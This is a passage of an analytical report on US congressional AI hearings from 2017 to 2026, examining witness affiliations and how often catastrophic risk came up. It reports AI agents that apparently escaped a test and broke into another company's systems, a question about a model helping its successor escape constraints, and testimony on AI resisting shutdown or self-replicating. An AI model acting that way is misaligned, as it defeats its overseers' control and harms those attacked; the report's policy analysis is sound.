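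The index divides witnesses into four sectors. The table's "Government" column covers witnesses from the government sector. The party control column, which is not part of the index, shows whether one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress ("unified") or not ("divided").

| Congress | Party control | Academia | Industry | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | Unified | 26% | 13% | 35% | 26% |
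| 116th (2019–20) | Divided | 35% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | Unified | 19% | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | Divided | 25% | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (first year) | Unified | 15% | 37% | 10% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses in the 119th Congress, although "other," which includes civil society and nonprofit organizations, is larger by roughly one person out of about 102. The description is defensible if "other" is just a leftover category, but a reader who saw only the headline would not learn that this category included more than a third of the witnesses.

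The growth in industry's share of witnesses since 2017 also starts from a very small base. The four percentages for the 115th Congress are consistent with a total of 23 witnesses, three of them from industry. If so, one more company witness would have raised industry's share from 13 to 17 percent. The later figures are more reliable, and they show industry's share rising by ten percentage points and academia's falling by ten between the 118th Congress and the first year of the 119th.

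### How AI hearings compare with others

AI hearings in 2025 had a far smaller share of government witnesses, and a far larger share from industry, than congressional hearings did from 1960 to 2018. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings in that earlier period. Of the witnesses whose affiliation could be classified, 25 percent were federal officials, 17 percent came from corporations, trade associations and agricultural groups, and 8 percent came from think tanks and universities. Part of the gap exists because the larger data set includes routine oversight of federal agencies, where officials are the obvious witnesses.

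The same study found that committees call more federal officials under unified government. Under divided government they call more witnesses from think tanks, universities and Congress's own staff and members, probably because the majority does not want to rely on experts who work for the other party's president. The academic share in AI hearings fits this pattern well. It rose in both Congresses with divided government and fell in both later ones with unified government. The government share fits until 2025, when it fell instead of rising. Five Congresses are too few to prove much, and some of the early percentages are based on a handful of people. Still, the drop in academic witnesses after 2024 may have as much to do with party control as with AI.

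Who testifies also depends on the purpose of the hearing. Ban and colleagues found more witnesses from universities, think tanks and federal agencies when a committee was exploring a subject, and more from trade associations, unions and membership groups when it was considering a specific bill. Academics could therefore testify less often as Congress moves from learning about AI to debating bills.

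*‘We want to know why’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. If the older pattern holds while the presidency stays Republican, committees will call more academics and think tank researchers. Catastrophic risk might then come up more often even if no legislator has changed their mind.

These figures don't apply to the UK because both data sets cover only Congress. UK committees invite anyone to submit written evidence, which lets little-known safety researchers contribute but also favors organizations with staff who can write submissions. A UK version of the table would need separate shares for people who submitted evidence and people the committee then questioned, so that readers could see whom the committee preferred to hear.

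### What an employer's name leaves out

The index has no separate sector for AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They work for AI companies, universities and nonprofits, so they are spread across at least three of the four columns.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing titled "Rogue AI," which a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held on September 30, 2026. Three of the five witnesses lead organizations that study the dangers of advanced AI: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The others were Paul Ohm, a law professor, and Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos.

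On June 11, the Senate Banking Committee heard from four witnesses. Mike Flynn represented the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. David Feith came from the Hudson Institute and Will Rinehart from the American Enterprise Institute, both think tanks. Sarah Myers West came from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects and criticizes large technology companies. Legis1, a political news service, judged that the first three largely sided with the Trump administration's policy of deregulation and that West was the only critic.

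A coder using the index's categories could put three of the five September witnesses and all four of the June witnesses under "other." Readers could not tell from the shares alone that most of the September panel worked on the dangers of AI, while most of the June panel favored light regulation.

Trade associations are especially hard to classify because many are nonprofits but speak for companies. Ban and colleagues counted them as business. The AI Index does not state where it puts them, and if they are under "other," it understates industry's presence. Think tanks are also hard to classify. The Ban data groups them with universities, so Rinehart would be in the same category as academic computer scientists.

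The same difficulty arises with a House hearing on AI regulation held on May 21, 2025. One witness came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and another from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Neither organization is a technology company, but R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* uses "pro-industry" for both witnesses.

Classifying witnesses by affiliation is still a sensible start, because committee staff know a person's employer when they decide whom to invite, while political leanings are hard to establish for hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers counting mentions of catastrophic risk should also record whether a witness works mainly on AI safety and whether they have ever worked for an AI company. House witnesses' CVs would often show both.

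### Six Senate hearings, counted three ways

Leach's March 2026 study examines the 21 people who testified at six hearings called "Oversight of AI," which the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. The recordings total 15 hours.

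According to the abstract, the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry," but the numbers are less clear. One passage counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but the methods section gives 21 witnesses, and the appendix names all 21. The first five hearings had 17 witnesses, and the appendix labels ten of them as tech industry at least in part. The passage may therefore date from a draft that left out the sixth hearing, though its total would still be one short.

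The share depends on what to do with people who have more than one label or have left the industry.

| Who counts as tech industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| People labeled tech industry and nothing else | 8 | 38% |
| The same, plus people with a second current label | 11 | 52% |
| The same, plus former industry staff | 13 | 62% |

The second row adds Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal; and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face. Counting them turns the minority under the first rule into a narrow majority. The third row adds Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee. Even a share of 62 percent only weakly supports the word "overwhelmingly."

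Bengio's classification is the most doubtful. The appendix gives his affiliations as the university and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, but labels him as both academia and tech industry, so the second rule counts him as an industry representative. Leach notes that he had signed a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

Even the strictest rule gives a much higher industry share than the 27 percent the AI Index reports for all AI hearings in the same Congress. The gap may be larger, since Leach labels the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast as media, and the index might well count him as industry. These hearings had fewer than one in six of that Congress's AI witnesses, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

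### Do industry witnesses shape what senators believe?

Leach grouped testimony into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that could help with climate change and cancer, but admitted that its current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed similar benefits at the second hearing as "enormously productive uses" and left out most of the doubt.

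Some speakers at the hearings said that nobody can stop AI's development. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

The last was "AI nationalism," the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta of the company Deep Media warned against copying Chinese regulation, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen "open markets, open societies, and democracy."

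If the witnesses gave senators these ideas, they should have spoken first. In the example about benefits, Altman did, testifying one hearing before Blumenthal's remark. In two others, the senator spoke first. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, while Coons made his remark at the first hearing and Gupta testified at the fifth. Leach also places a comment by Dally about keeping America's lead in the first hearing, but the appendix lists Dally only in the third. Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM testified at the first hearing, so they could have influenced Booker or Coons, but the quotations from them are about protecting innovation, not rivalry with China.

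The boldest claim about benefits came from an academic rather than from industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the second hearing that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Senators could have become optimistic about AI by listening to academics or reading the news.

The study's design makes it hard to tell these possibilities apart. Leach set out to find beliefs that rested on older ideas of technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest, and gives representative examples of each rather than counts. A stronger test would compare what the same senators said before and after the hearings, or compare committees that heard many industry witnesses with those that heard few.

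Some influence on lawmakers may also happen in private, where there is no transcript. AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI* reports that Sarah West of AI Now thought the friendly tone of Altman's hearing showed how well private events had worked, including a dinner he had with lawmakers. West is a committed critic of the industry and was giving an opinion, but her explanation is plausible. If she is right, industry shaped senators' views mostly before the hearing, and the testimony is weak evidence of how it did so.

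The strongest argument against the claim is that people from industry have themselves raised catastrophic risk. Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Saunders also warned of catastrophe during the series. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a similar warning in June 2025, as did Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, in September 2026. Industry witnesses therefore do more than present a comfortable view of their products, and a rise in their share of witnesses need not mean less talk about catastrophe.

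Leach argues that senators can accept the danger and still believe that nobody can slow AI down. This defends the study better than the reply that such warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is. Blumenthal, for example, thought that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause. Counting passages cannot refute Leach's argument, because a senator may mention catastrophe often and still think Congress cannot prevent it. The study shows fairly well that witnesses and senators shared certain beliefs, but it does not show that the senators learned them from industry.

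### Invited witnesses who declined

All these figures leave out people who refused to come. Ban and colleagues say witnesses are often eager to accept an invitation. Committees can subpoena reluctant witnesses, which legally requires them to testify. But some prominent people in AI have turned invitations down.

The "Rogue AI" hearing in September 2026 dealt largely with an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders had to explain what the agents had done. Liu reported that Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chair, said OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined to appear. On July 29, however, Altman had said he was meeting some senators to talk about OpenAI's upcoming models, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models with US senators*.

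Jensen Huang of Nvidia refused one invitation to testify in 2026 and accepted another. In June he turned down a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's ranking member, to testify to the committee about chip sales to China, and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters (Stan, 2026, *Huang declines Senate testimony on Nvidia China chip sales*). In November the committee's chair, Tim Scott, invited him and said the committee could subpoena him if he declined (EconoTimes, 2026, *Senate Panel Invites Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Testify*).

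Huang, who was no longer Nvidia's chief executive, agreed within days, as Stanciuc reported. He had testified by December 3, when Bell published *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (2026). The threat of a subpoena probably helped. But US investigators also suspected by then that a Singapore company had diverted Nvidia chips to China, so he may have been under more pressure to testify regardless of who asked. Both invitations concerned chips and China, so his absence in June probably had little effect on discussion of catastrophic risk.

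The minority party has the same difficulty in the House. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, could arrange that, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Democrats sent OpenAI written questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. That question is clearly about loss of control, but a count based on hearing transcripts would miss it.

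The AI Index counts appearances, not refusals to testify. Refusals could raise or lower the number of times catastrophic risk comes up. If Altman had attended in September, members might have pressed him on loss of control, or they might have spent their five minutes on OpenAI's legal liability and asked the safety researchers less. Researchers could keep a separate list of refusals, but it would be incomplete because the public often learns of a refusal only when a legislator announces it, which legislators have more reason to do when the witness is famous.

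## What did US hearings say about catastrophe in 2023 and 2024?

Sam Altman testified willingly before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By Senator Josh Hawley's account, he declined to testify in September 2026. In the sixteen months after his 2023 testimony, other witnesses warned Congress of human extinction, engineered pandemics and AI that people could not control. Some committees spent much of an afternoon on these dangers, while others heard about them once before turning to copyright.

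### Senate Judiciary, May 2023

Altman testified with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor. Thirteen senators spoke, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript published on Tech Policy Press. Two of the thirteen (15 percent) raised the possibility that AI could kill everyone, and neither discussed it for long.

Richard Blumenthal, the chair, raised the subject first, quoting Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman and Montgomery both answered the question about jobs. Marcus then told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment, and that Altman had never said what it was. Altman responded that the industry might seriously harm the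 world and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," but he still didn't say how.

This exchange is hard to code. Blumenthal quoted a statement about the end of humanity, so the passage counts as a mention of extinction. But he was reporting someone else's view, and his own stated worry was about jobs. Altman's reply counts only as "unspecified danger" under a rule that requires a named harm, although the quotation that prompted it makes his meaning fairly easy to guess.

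John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, intentionally or not, "to kill all of us," and to name two or three reforms they would make. Montgomery wanted transparency and rules for the riskiest uses. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, an agency that could recall products, and money for safety research. Only Altman addressed Kennedy's assumption directly. He proposed a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether he would be qualified to run such a system.

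Biological weapons came up when Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under a licensing law. Altman suggested the power to manipulate people's beliefs and to "help create novel biological agents." Ossoff then moved on to police use of AI predictions. Loss of control and biological weapons each got a sentence or so from one witness, in reply to open questions, and no senator followed up on either.

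Senators spent most of the session on other subjects, such as fake election information, songs in the style of Garth Brooks, the decline of local newspapers, children's safety, languages other than English, and the power of a few large companies. Many wanted to avoid repeating what they saw as Congress's failure to regulate social media. They also discussed at length whether AI needed its own federal agency, which could address catastrophic risks or much smaller harms.

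Late in the hearing, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risks." This was only a mild complaint, since he thought AGI might be 50 years away. Altman called the focus on current risks "appropriate," though he also wanted Congress to prepare for more capable systems. A few minutes later Hawley, the ranking member, read out the harms he had noted during the hearing: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and damage to elections. He then asked, "Did I miss anything?" His list did not include catastrophe, even though Kennedy had spoken of everyone dying about an hour earlier. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) likewise put election integrity and company liability in its headline.

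Public transcripts may understate what senators had heard. Blumenthal said the subcommittee had not dealt with national security that day, but that classified briefings on AI had "abounded" for members of the Armed Services Committee, where he also sat.

The transcript also mistakenly includes Altman's answer about a six-month pause in AI development as part of Hawley's question, under Hawley's name. The answer includes a remark that OpenAI saw no reason to fear creating "something dangerous" just by training its next model.

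### House Science, June 2023

Two weeks after Altman testified, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The statement made headlines around the world but had little visible effect on the House Science Committee's June 22 hearing on how AI could advance "the national interest."

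*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that the committee heard five witnesses and that 16 of its members spoke. Frank Lucas, the chair, opened by discussing innovation and China's growing output of AI research. Zoe Lofgren, the ranking member, listed misinformation, discrimination and cybersecurity, then added that some people had "posited existential risks to the very nature of our society." She was reporting someone else's view, and the risk she described was to the nature of society, not to the survival of humanity. She then turned to intellectual property.

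Only Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican and emergency doctor, clearly raised loss of control. After joking that he had seen "documentaries like Terminator and Star Trek," he said that AI systems might start to outthink people and could harm them. He asked what guardrails would keep people "not only employed, but actually safe." Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist at Harvard, replied that such scenarios were "very, very far" off. She wanted Congress to focus on existing harms, such as algorithms that wrongly kept people of color off kidney transplant lists. McCormick then asked about Taiwan's chip factories.

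Her argument was about priorities as well as probability. She suggested that legislators should not spend their time on a machine that does not exist if nobody can yet fix a faulty transplant algorithm. Nobody at the hearing argued in response that distant dangers may need the longest preparation.

Jason Matheny, who led the research organization RAND, came closest to describing a catastrophe. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how to keep research open without endangering national security. Matheny replied that people might misuse the largest models to develop cyber weapons, biological weapons and "massive disinformation attacks," so developers should test them before publishing them. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face objected that secrecy would slow the United States more than China. When Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked about phishing emails, Matheny warned that AI could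 also write offensive cyber weapons on a larger scale than existing state programs. He named no target or level of damage, so his answer doesn't quite count as a warning of cyber catastrophe.

A third member, California Republican Darrell Issa, mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* but said he was thinking instead of "destruction of the building blocks of intellectual property."

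The count for this hearing is one member in 16 (6 percent), or two (13 percent) if Lofgren's sentence qualifies. Nearly all the rest of the hearing was about copyright, the workforce, bias, open-source software and competition with China. McCormick's opening remarks, which mentioned "algorithmic biases" and adversarial attacks, pose a smaller problem for coders because he revealed that ChatGPT had written them. Blumenthal had opened the May hearing similarly, playing a clone of his own voice reading a ChatGPT text about privacy, disinformation and discrimination. It seems sensible to exclude both passages from a count of what legislators care about.

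### Senate Judiciary, July 2023

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on July 25. The hearing was the full Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The three witnesses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had all signed the extinction statement.

Blumenthal spoke very differently than he had in May. In his opening remarks, he said people were fascinated by the image of an AI "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating," which might create "pandemic-grade viruses." In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he also describes an AI that resists being turned off and one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened. He said the witnesses had given "objective, fact-based views" of the dangers, "potentially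 even human extinction." He still mentioned jobs, but now as a separate danger: "The dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs."

The witnesses' written testimony probably explains part of this change. Blumenthal told them he had read it and that it reinforced the public's nightmares. He also said he had repeatedly heard the word "scary" from people in Connecticut and elsewhere since the last hearing.

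The three witnesses stressed different dangers. Amodei described bias, privacy and misinformation as present problems, and models that threatened humanity by acting on their own as a longer-term one. He spent most of his five minutes on the period in between, when AI might help many more people misuse biology. He said that making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, which helps keep the public safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that the models of the time could fill in some of the missing steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably." Extrapolating from past progress, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years.

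Bengio was more concerned with loss of control. He and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might take only a few years or decades. He thought five years would be too short to prepare for systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. He asked for licensing and far more safety research. He also asked for work on defenses against "rogue AIs," because some people would ignore any regulation.

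Russell described the same problem as keeping power "forever over entities more powerful than ourselves." An AI system will pursue even a badly specified goal, as he thought social media algorithms had done when they learned to polarize users to win clicks. He said nobody even knows what goals large language models have. He proposed a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

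After these warnings, Blumenthal first asked each witness about threats to the 2024 election, and they discussed deepfakes, watermarks and fake accounts. Hawley then asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. In his opening statement, Hawley had said that the "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI, and Amy Klobuchar had spoken mainly about elections in hers. Of the three senators who made opening statements, only Blumenthal, the chair, mentioned a catastrophe.

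Blumenthal came back to the subject in a later round. He said superhuman AI made him think of a system that could "on its own develop a pandemic virus" or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply, and he asked whether countermeasures were within reach. Amodei said the government first needed ways to measure the danger, since otherwise an approval process would be a rubber stamp. Bengio guessed that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but not impossible. Russell wanted computers that run only programs proven to be safe. All three witnesses answered Blumenthal at length about loss of control, a sustained exchange of the kind the May hearing had lacked.

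Hawley raised a different security concern when he asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of AI chips. That is a serious danger, but it belongs in the China category because the harm he described was an interruption in production.

Three organizations emphasized different parts of the hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised a "substantive discussion of existential risks" and noted that privacy, misinformation and jobs also came up. The center campaigns for AI safety laws, so it had reason to emphasize existential risks. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* quoted his warning to "beware of what it will do" in its subtitle, but began its list of topics with election security. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On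 Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) began with Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. A researcher who coded press releases instead of the hearing itself could easily conclude that extinction had hardly come up.

The hearing had the fullest discussion of extinction, but fewer senators attended it than the May hearing, which barely discussed the subject. The official record lists five senators as present, while 13 spoke in May. Blumenthal said that many senators were flying back that day, which may explain the difference.

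### Senate Homeland Security, September 2023

On September 19 a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on threats from advanced technology. Maggie Hassan, its chair, said that Congress had paid a lot of attention to many of AI's risks to public safety, but that "there has been less focus on so-called catastrophic risks." Her example was AI that helps terrorists develop and use unconventional weapons. Her description fits the May and June hearings well. July was the main exception, though the questions then still began with elections.

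Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's ranking member, said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. He spoke of "enormous risks to humanity at large," a phrase too vague to assign to any one category, and also listed national security and jobs. This was the only session described here in which both leaders, one from each party, started from fear of the technology.

Witnesses in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) disagreed about biological weapons. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described AI as the latest of several technologies making such weapons easier to develop. He said the American biological weapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps with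 only a handful of trained staff, though its attempts failed. Gene editing had since become so cheap that even amateurs could modify viruses.

Jeff Alstott of RAND went further, saying that existing AI could already help people plan and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics, and that without safeguards a lone attacker might eventually be able to kill millions. He compared the threat with nuclear weapons. Someone who learns how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, but a virus replicates using the victim's own cells. He therefore saw information as the last real barrier to a biological attack, and argued that AI makes it easier to overcome.

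Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had also testified to the House Science Committee in June, doubted that last step. He said the information barrier was "already extremely low," so chatbots might not change much, and other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott also wanted such screening, so the two men disagreed more about how much of the danger came from AI than about what to do.

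Alstott told Hassan that RAND was comparing teams that planned a biological attack with and without AI, but had not finished. RAND published the results in January 2024 and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. This supported Murdick's position for the models of 2023, but did not settle Alstott's larger concern, which was whether better models would help attackers more.

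Hassan's questions show how closed meetings can influence public hearings. She said an AI researcher had told senators at a private forum the week before that his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI to give instructions for making a biological weapon. She asked Alstott whether terrorists could exploit such methods. She then asked about drug gangs using AI to design new forms of fentanyl, and then about AI behaving in unintended ways while running critical infrastructure. Two of her three questions were clearly about catastrophe or close to it.

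Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." He said he had understood only about half of the recommendations and doubted that senators could turn them into a bill. He asked who in government should take charge. Allen offered some comfort by recalling that electric light had caused fires and deaths until companies and government agencies made it safe. Alstott said that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that none had clear responsibility for a model that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed."

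### The closed forum of December 2023

The private meeting that Hassan mentioned was the first of nine AI Insight Forums that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organized with three colleagues that autumn. The eighth, on December 6, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." The public could not attend, but participants submitted written statements, which Schumer's office published. The statements do not show what the senators asked or whether they found the warnings convincing.

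Bengio and Russell took part again, but the organizers had also invited skeptics of catastrophic risk. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in her statement against building policy around doomsday scenarios. So did Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's deep learning research team and has long argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Both statements count as mentions of catastrophe but not as concern about it.

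The forum's share of the program may be more informative than the statements. Senate leaders devoted one of the nine sessions to doomsday scenarios, and the others covered subjects such as innovation, the workforce, elections, privacy and copyright. That count is rough, because another session was about national security and may well have included biological and cyber weapons.

### Senate Judiciary, 2024

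In 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee continued its "Oversight of AI" series with two hearings on narrower subjects, which gave participants little reason to discuss pandemics or rogue AI. In January it heard from news publishers, a broadcasters' association and a journalism professor about AI companies that train models on news articles without paying for them. The April hearing was about election deepfakes, three months after New Hampshire voters received robocalls imitating President Joe Biden's voice. The witnesses were the state's top election official and three executives of companies that make or detect synthetic media.

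For its September 17, 2024, session, the subcommittee invited people who had worked inside AI companies or close to them. Helen Toner had left OpenAI's board shortly after it briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. She told senators that several leading companies were seriously trying to build AGI, and that many of their staff thought the results could include "literal human extinction."

William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that year, thought AGI might arrive in as little as three years. He warned that such systems could carry out cyberattacks or help create biological weapons, and that nobody knew how to keep them under control. He cited o1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier, as a first step toward the biological danger. Together, the two witnesses covered extinction, loss of control and biological weapons, and the cyber risk was at least close to the threshold.

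The other two witnesses gave more weight to present problems. Margaret Mitchell, who had led an AI ethics team at Google, focused on how poorly companies test and document their systems. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, called voluntary self-regulation a myth and urged the senators to pass bills they had already written, advice that would apply to deepfakes as much as to AGI.

This contrast is fairly strong evidence that the choice of subject and witnesses affects how much a hearing discusses extinction, because the subcommittee, its chair and its ranking member were the same in April and September. Extinction became a major subject when the subcommittee invited people who had worked on AGI, as it had in July 2023.

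### Was 2023 a peak?

Calling 2023 a peak could mean that Congress held more AI hearings that year than in any other, or that catastrophe took up a larger share of the discussion. There is good evidence for the first. The number of witnesses reached 131 in 2023 and was lower in both 2024 and 2025. At about four witnesses per hearing, that would mean roughly 33 hearings in 2023. The calendar was also crowded. At the May hearing, Alex Padilla said he had been going back and forth to another Senate hearing on AI that same morning, and Chris Coons announced two more on patents and copyright for June and July.

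Many of the additional hearings were therefore about other subjects. Catastrophe's share of hearings can fall as the total rises if most of the new ones are about copyright or government purchasing.

These sessions allow only a small test of what share of the talk was about catastrophe. The table counts witnesses who warned in spoken testimony of a harm in at least one of the four categories. It leaves out those who only dismissed or played down such a harm, as Chowdhury and Murdick did.

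| Session | Witnesses who warned of catastrophe | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, May 2023 | 1 of 3 (Altman) | 33% |
| House Science, June 2023 | 1 of 5 (Matheny) | 20% |
| Senate Judiciary, July 2023 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Senate Homeland Security, September 2023 | 2 of 3 (Allen, Alstott) | 67% |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2024 | At least 2 of 4 (Toner, Saunders) | At least 50% |

Seven of the 14 witnesses at the four sessions of 2023 (50 percent) gave such a warning, as did two of the four at the insiders' hearing of 2024. The subcommittee also heard eight witnesses that year in two hearings on journalism and deepfakes. If none of them mentioned a catastrophe, as seems likely, the share for all three 2024 hearings is two in 12, or 17 percent. The share therefore appears to fall from 2023 to 2024 only if the hearings on journalism and deepfakes are included.

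The 2023 figure of 50 percent has the same weakness. It comes from some of that year's best-known sessions, and people remember two of them because of what witnesses said about catastrophe. Adding the many hearings on narrower subjects would probably lower the figure a lot. Sessions within 2023 also ranged from 20 to 100 percent, a wider gap than any difference between the years that so few sessions could reliably show.

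The record therefore supports a 2023 peak in the number of hearings, at least through 2025, but not in the share of talk about catastrophe. The total amount of such talk may well have been higher in 2023 than in 2024, since there were more hearings and several dealt with the subject at length. Confirming this would require coding all of the roughly 33 hearings from 2023, and those from 2024, by the same rules.

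## How did US hearings change in 2025 and 2026?

Republicans won the Senate and kept the House in November 2024, so their committee chairs chose the topics of congressional hearings from January 2025. Catastrophic risk was almost absent from the best-known AI hearing that spring, but it gradually returned in later hearings. Members of a House committee asked about loss of control in June 2025, and two House panels discussed biological and cyber risks that December. In September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held an afternoon hearing on AI agents that had escaped from one company's test and attacked another company.

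### Senate Commerce, May 2025

Sam Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, almost two years after his first testimony. He testified about American competitiveness before Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee, alongside Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud computing company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Zvi Mowshowitz found "almost zero mentions of any catastrophic risks, zero of existential risks."

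His post is a better guide to the mood than to the exact count, because he cut the hearing by about 80 percent and rewrote most of it as satire, keeping quotation marks for words that people actually spoke. In one of those quotations, Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana joked about loss of control without expressing concern about it. He told the executives he was "worried about Terminator and Skynet coming after us" but would sleep better knowing they were "behind the wheel." He then asked what they needed from the government to win the AI race, and Smith asked for more electricians.

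Altman's position changed more. In 2023 he had proposed an agency to license powerful AI systems. Now he said requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous." When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He still told Senator Brian Shatz that some policy was good, but said he had become "more afraid that it could go too far."

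Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a different political mood. Altman told Shatz that he had learned more about how the world works. Either explanation could be true, and the effect on a count of catastrophic risk mentions is the same. None of the four witnesses in 2025 volunteered that the technology could go badly wrong, as an industry witness had in 2023.

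Democrats also said little about catastrophic risk. Amy Klobuchar quoted a columnist who could not tell whether AI was leading people to heaven or hell, but the dangers she named were scams and other harmful uses. John Hickenlooper asked about independent safety evaluations without describing what they should prevent. Andy Kim asked what exactly the race with China was about, and whether countries that bought American chips would also use American software.

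Catastrophic risk did figure indirectly in the debate over regulation. Mowshowitz complained that speakers kept misdescribing SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Senators and witnesses could therefore criticize a bill about catastrophic risk while discussing only its cost to business.

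The House was having the same argument over its Energy and Commerce Committee's proposal, part of a budget bill, to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On May 21 one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation and American leadership, the session with the two "pro-industry" witnesses. The proposal would have blocked state laws like SB 1047, as well as laws on deepfakes and hiring, but a member could easily take a side by talking only about the burden of 50 different sets of rules.

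Mowshowitz expected the mood to change again, perhaps quickly. Seven weeks later, the China committee held a hearing that included questions about losing control of AI.

### From the Action Plan to biosecurity

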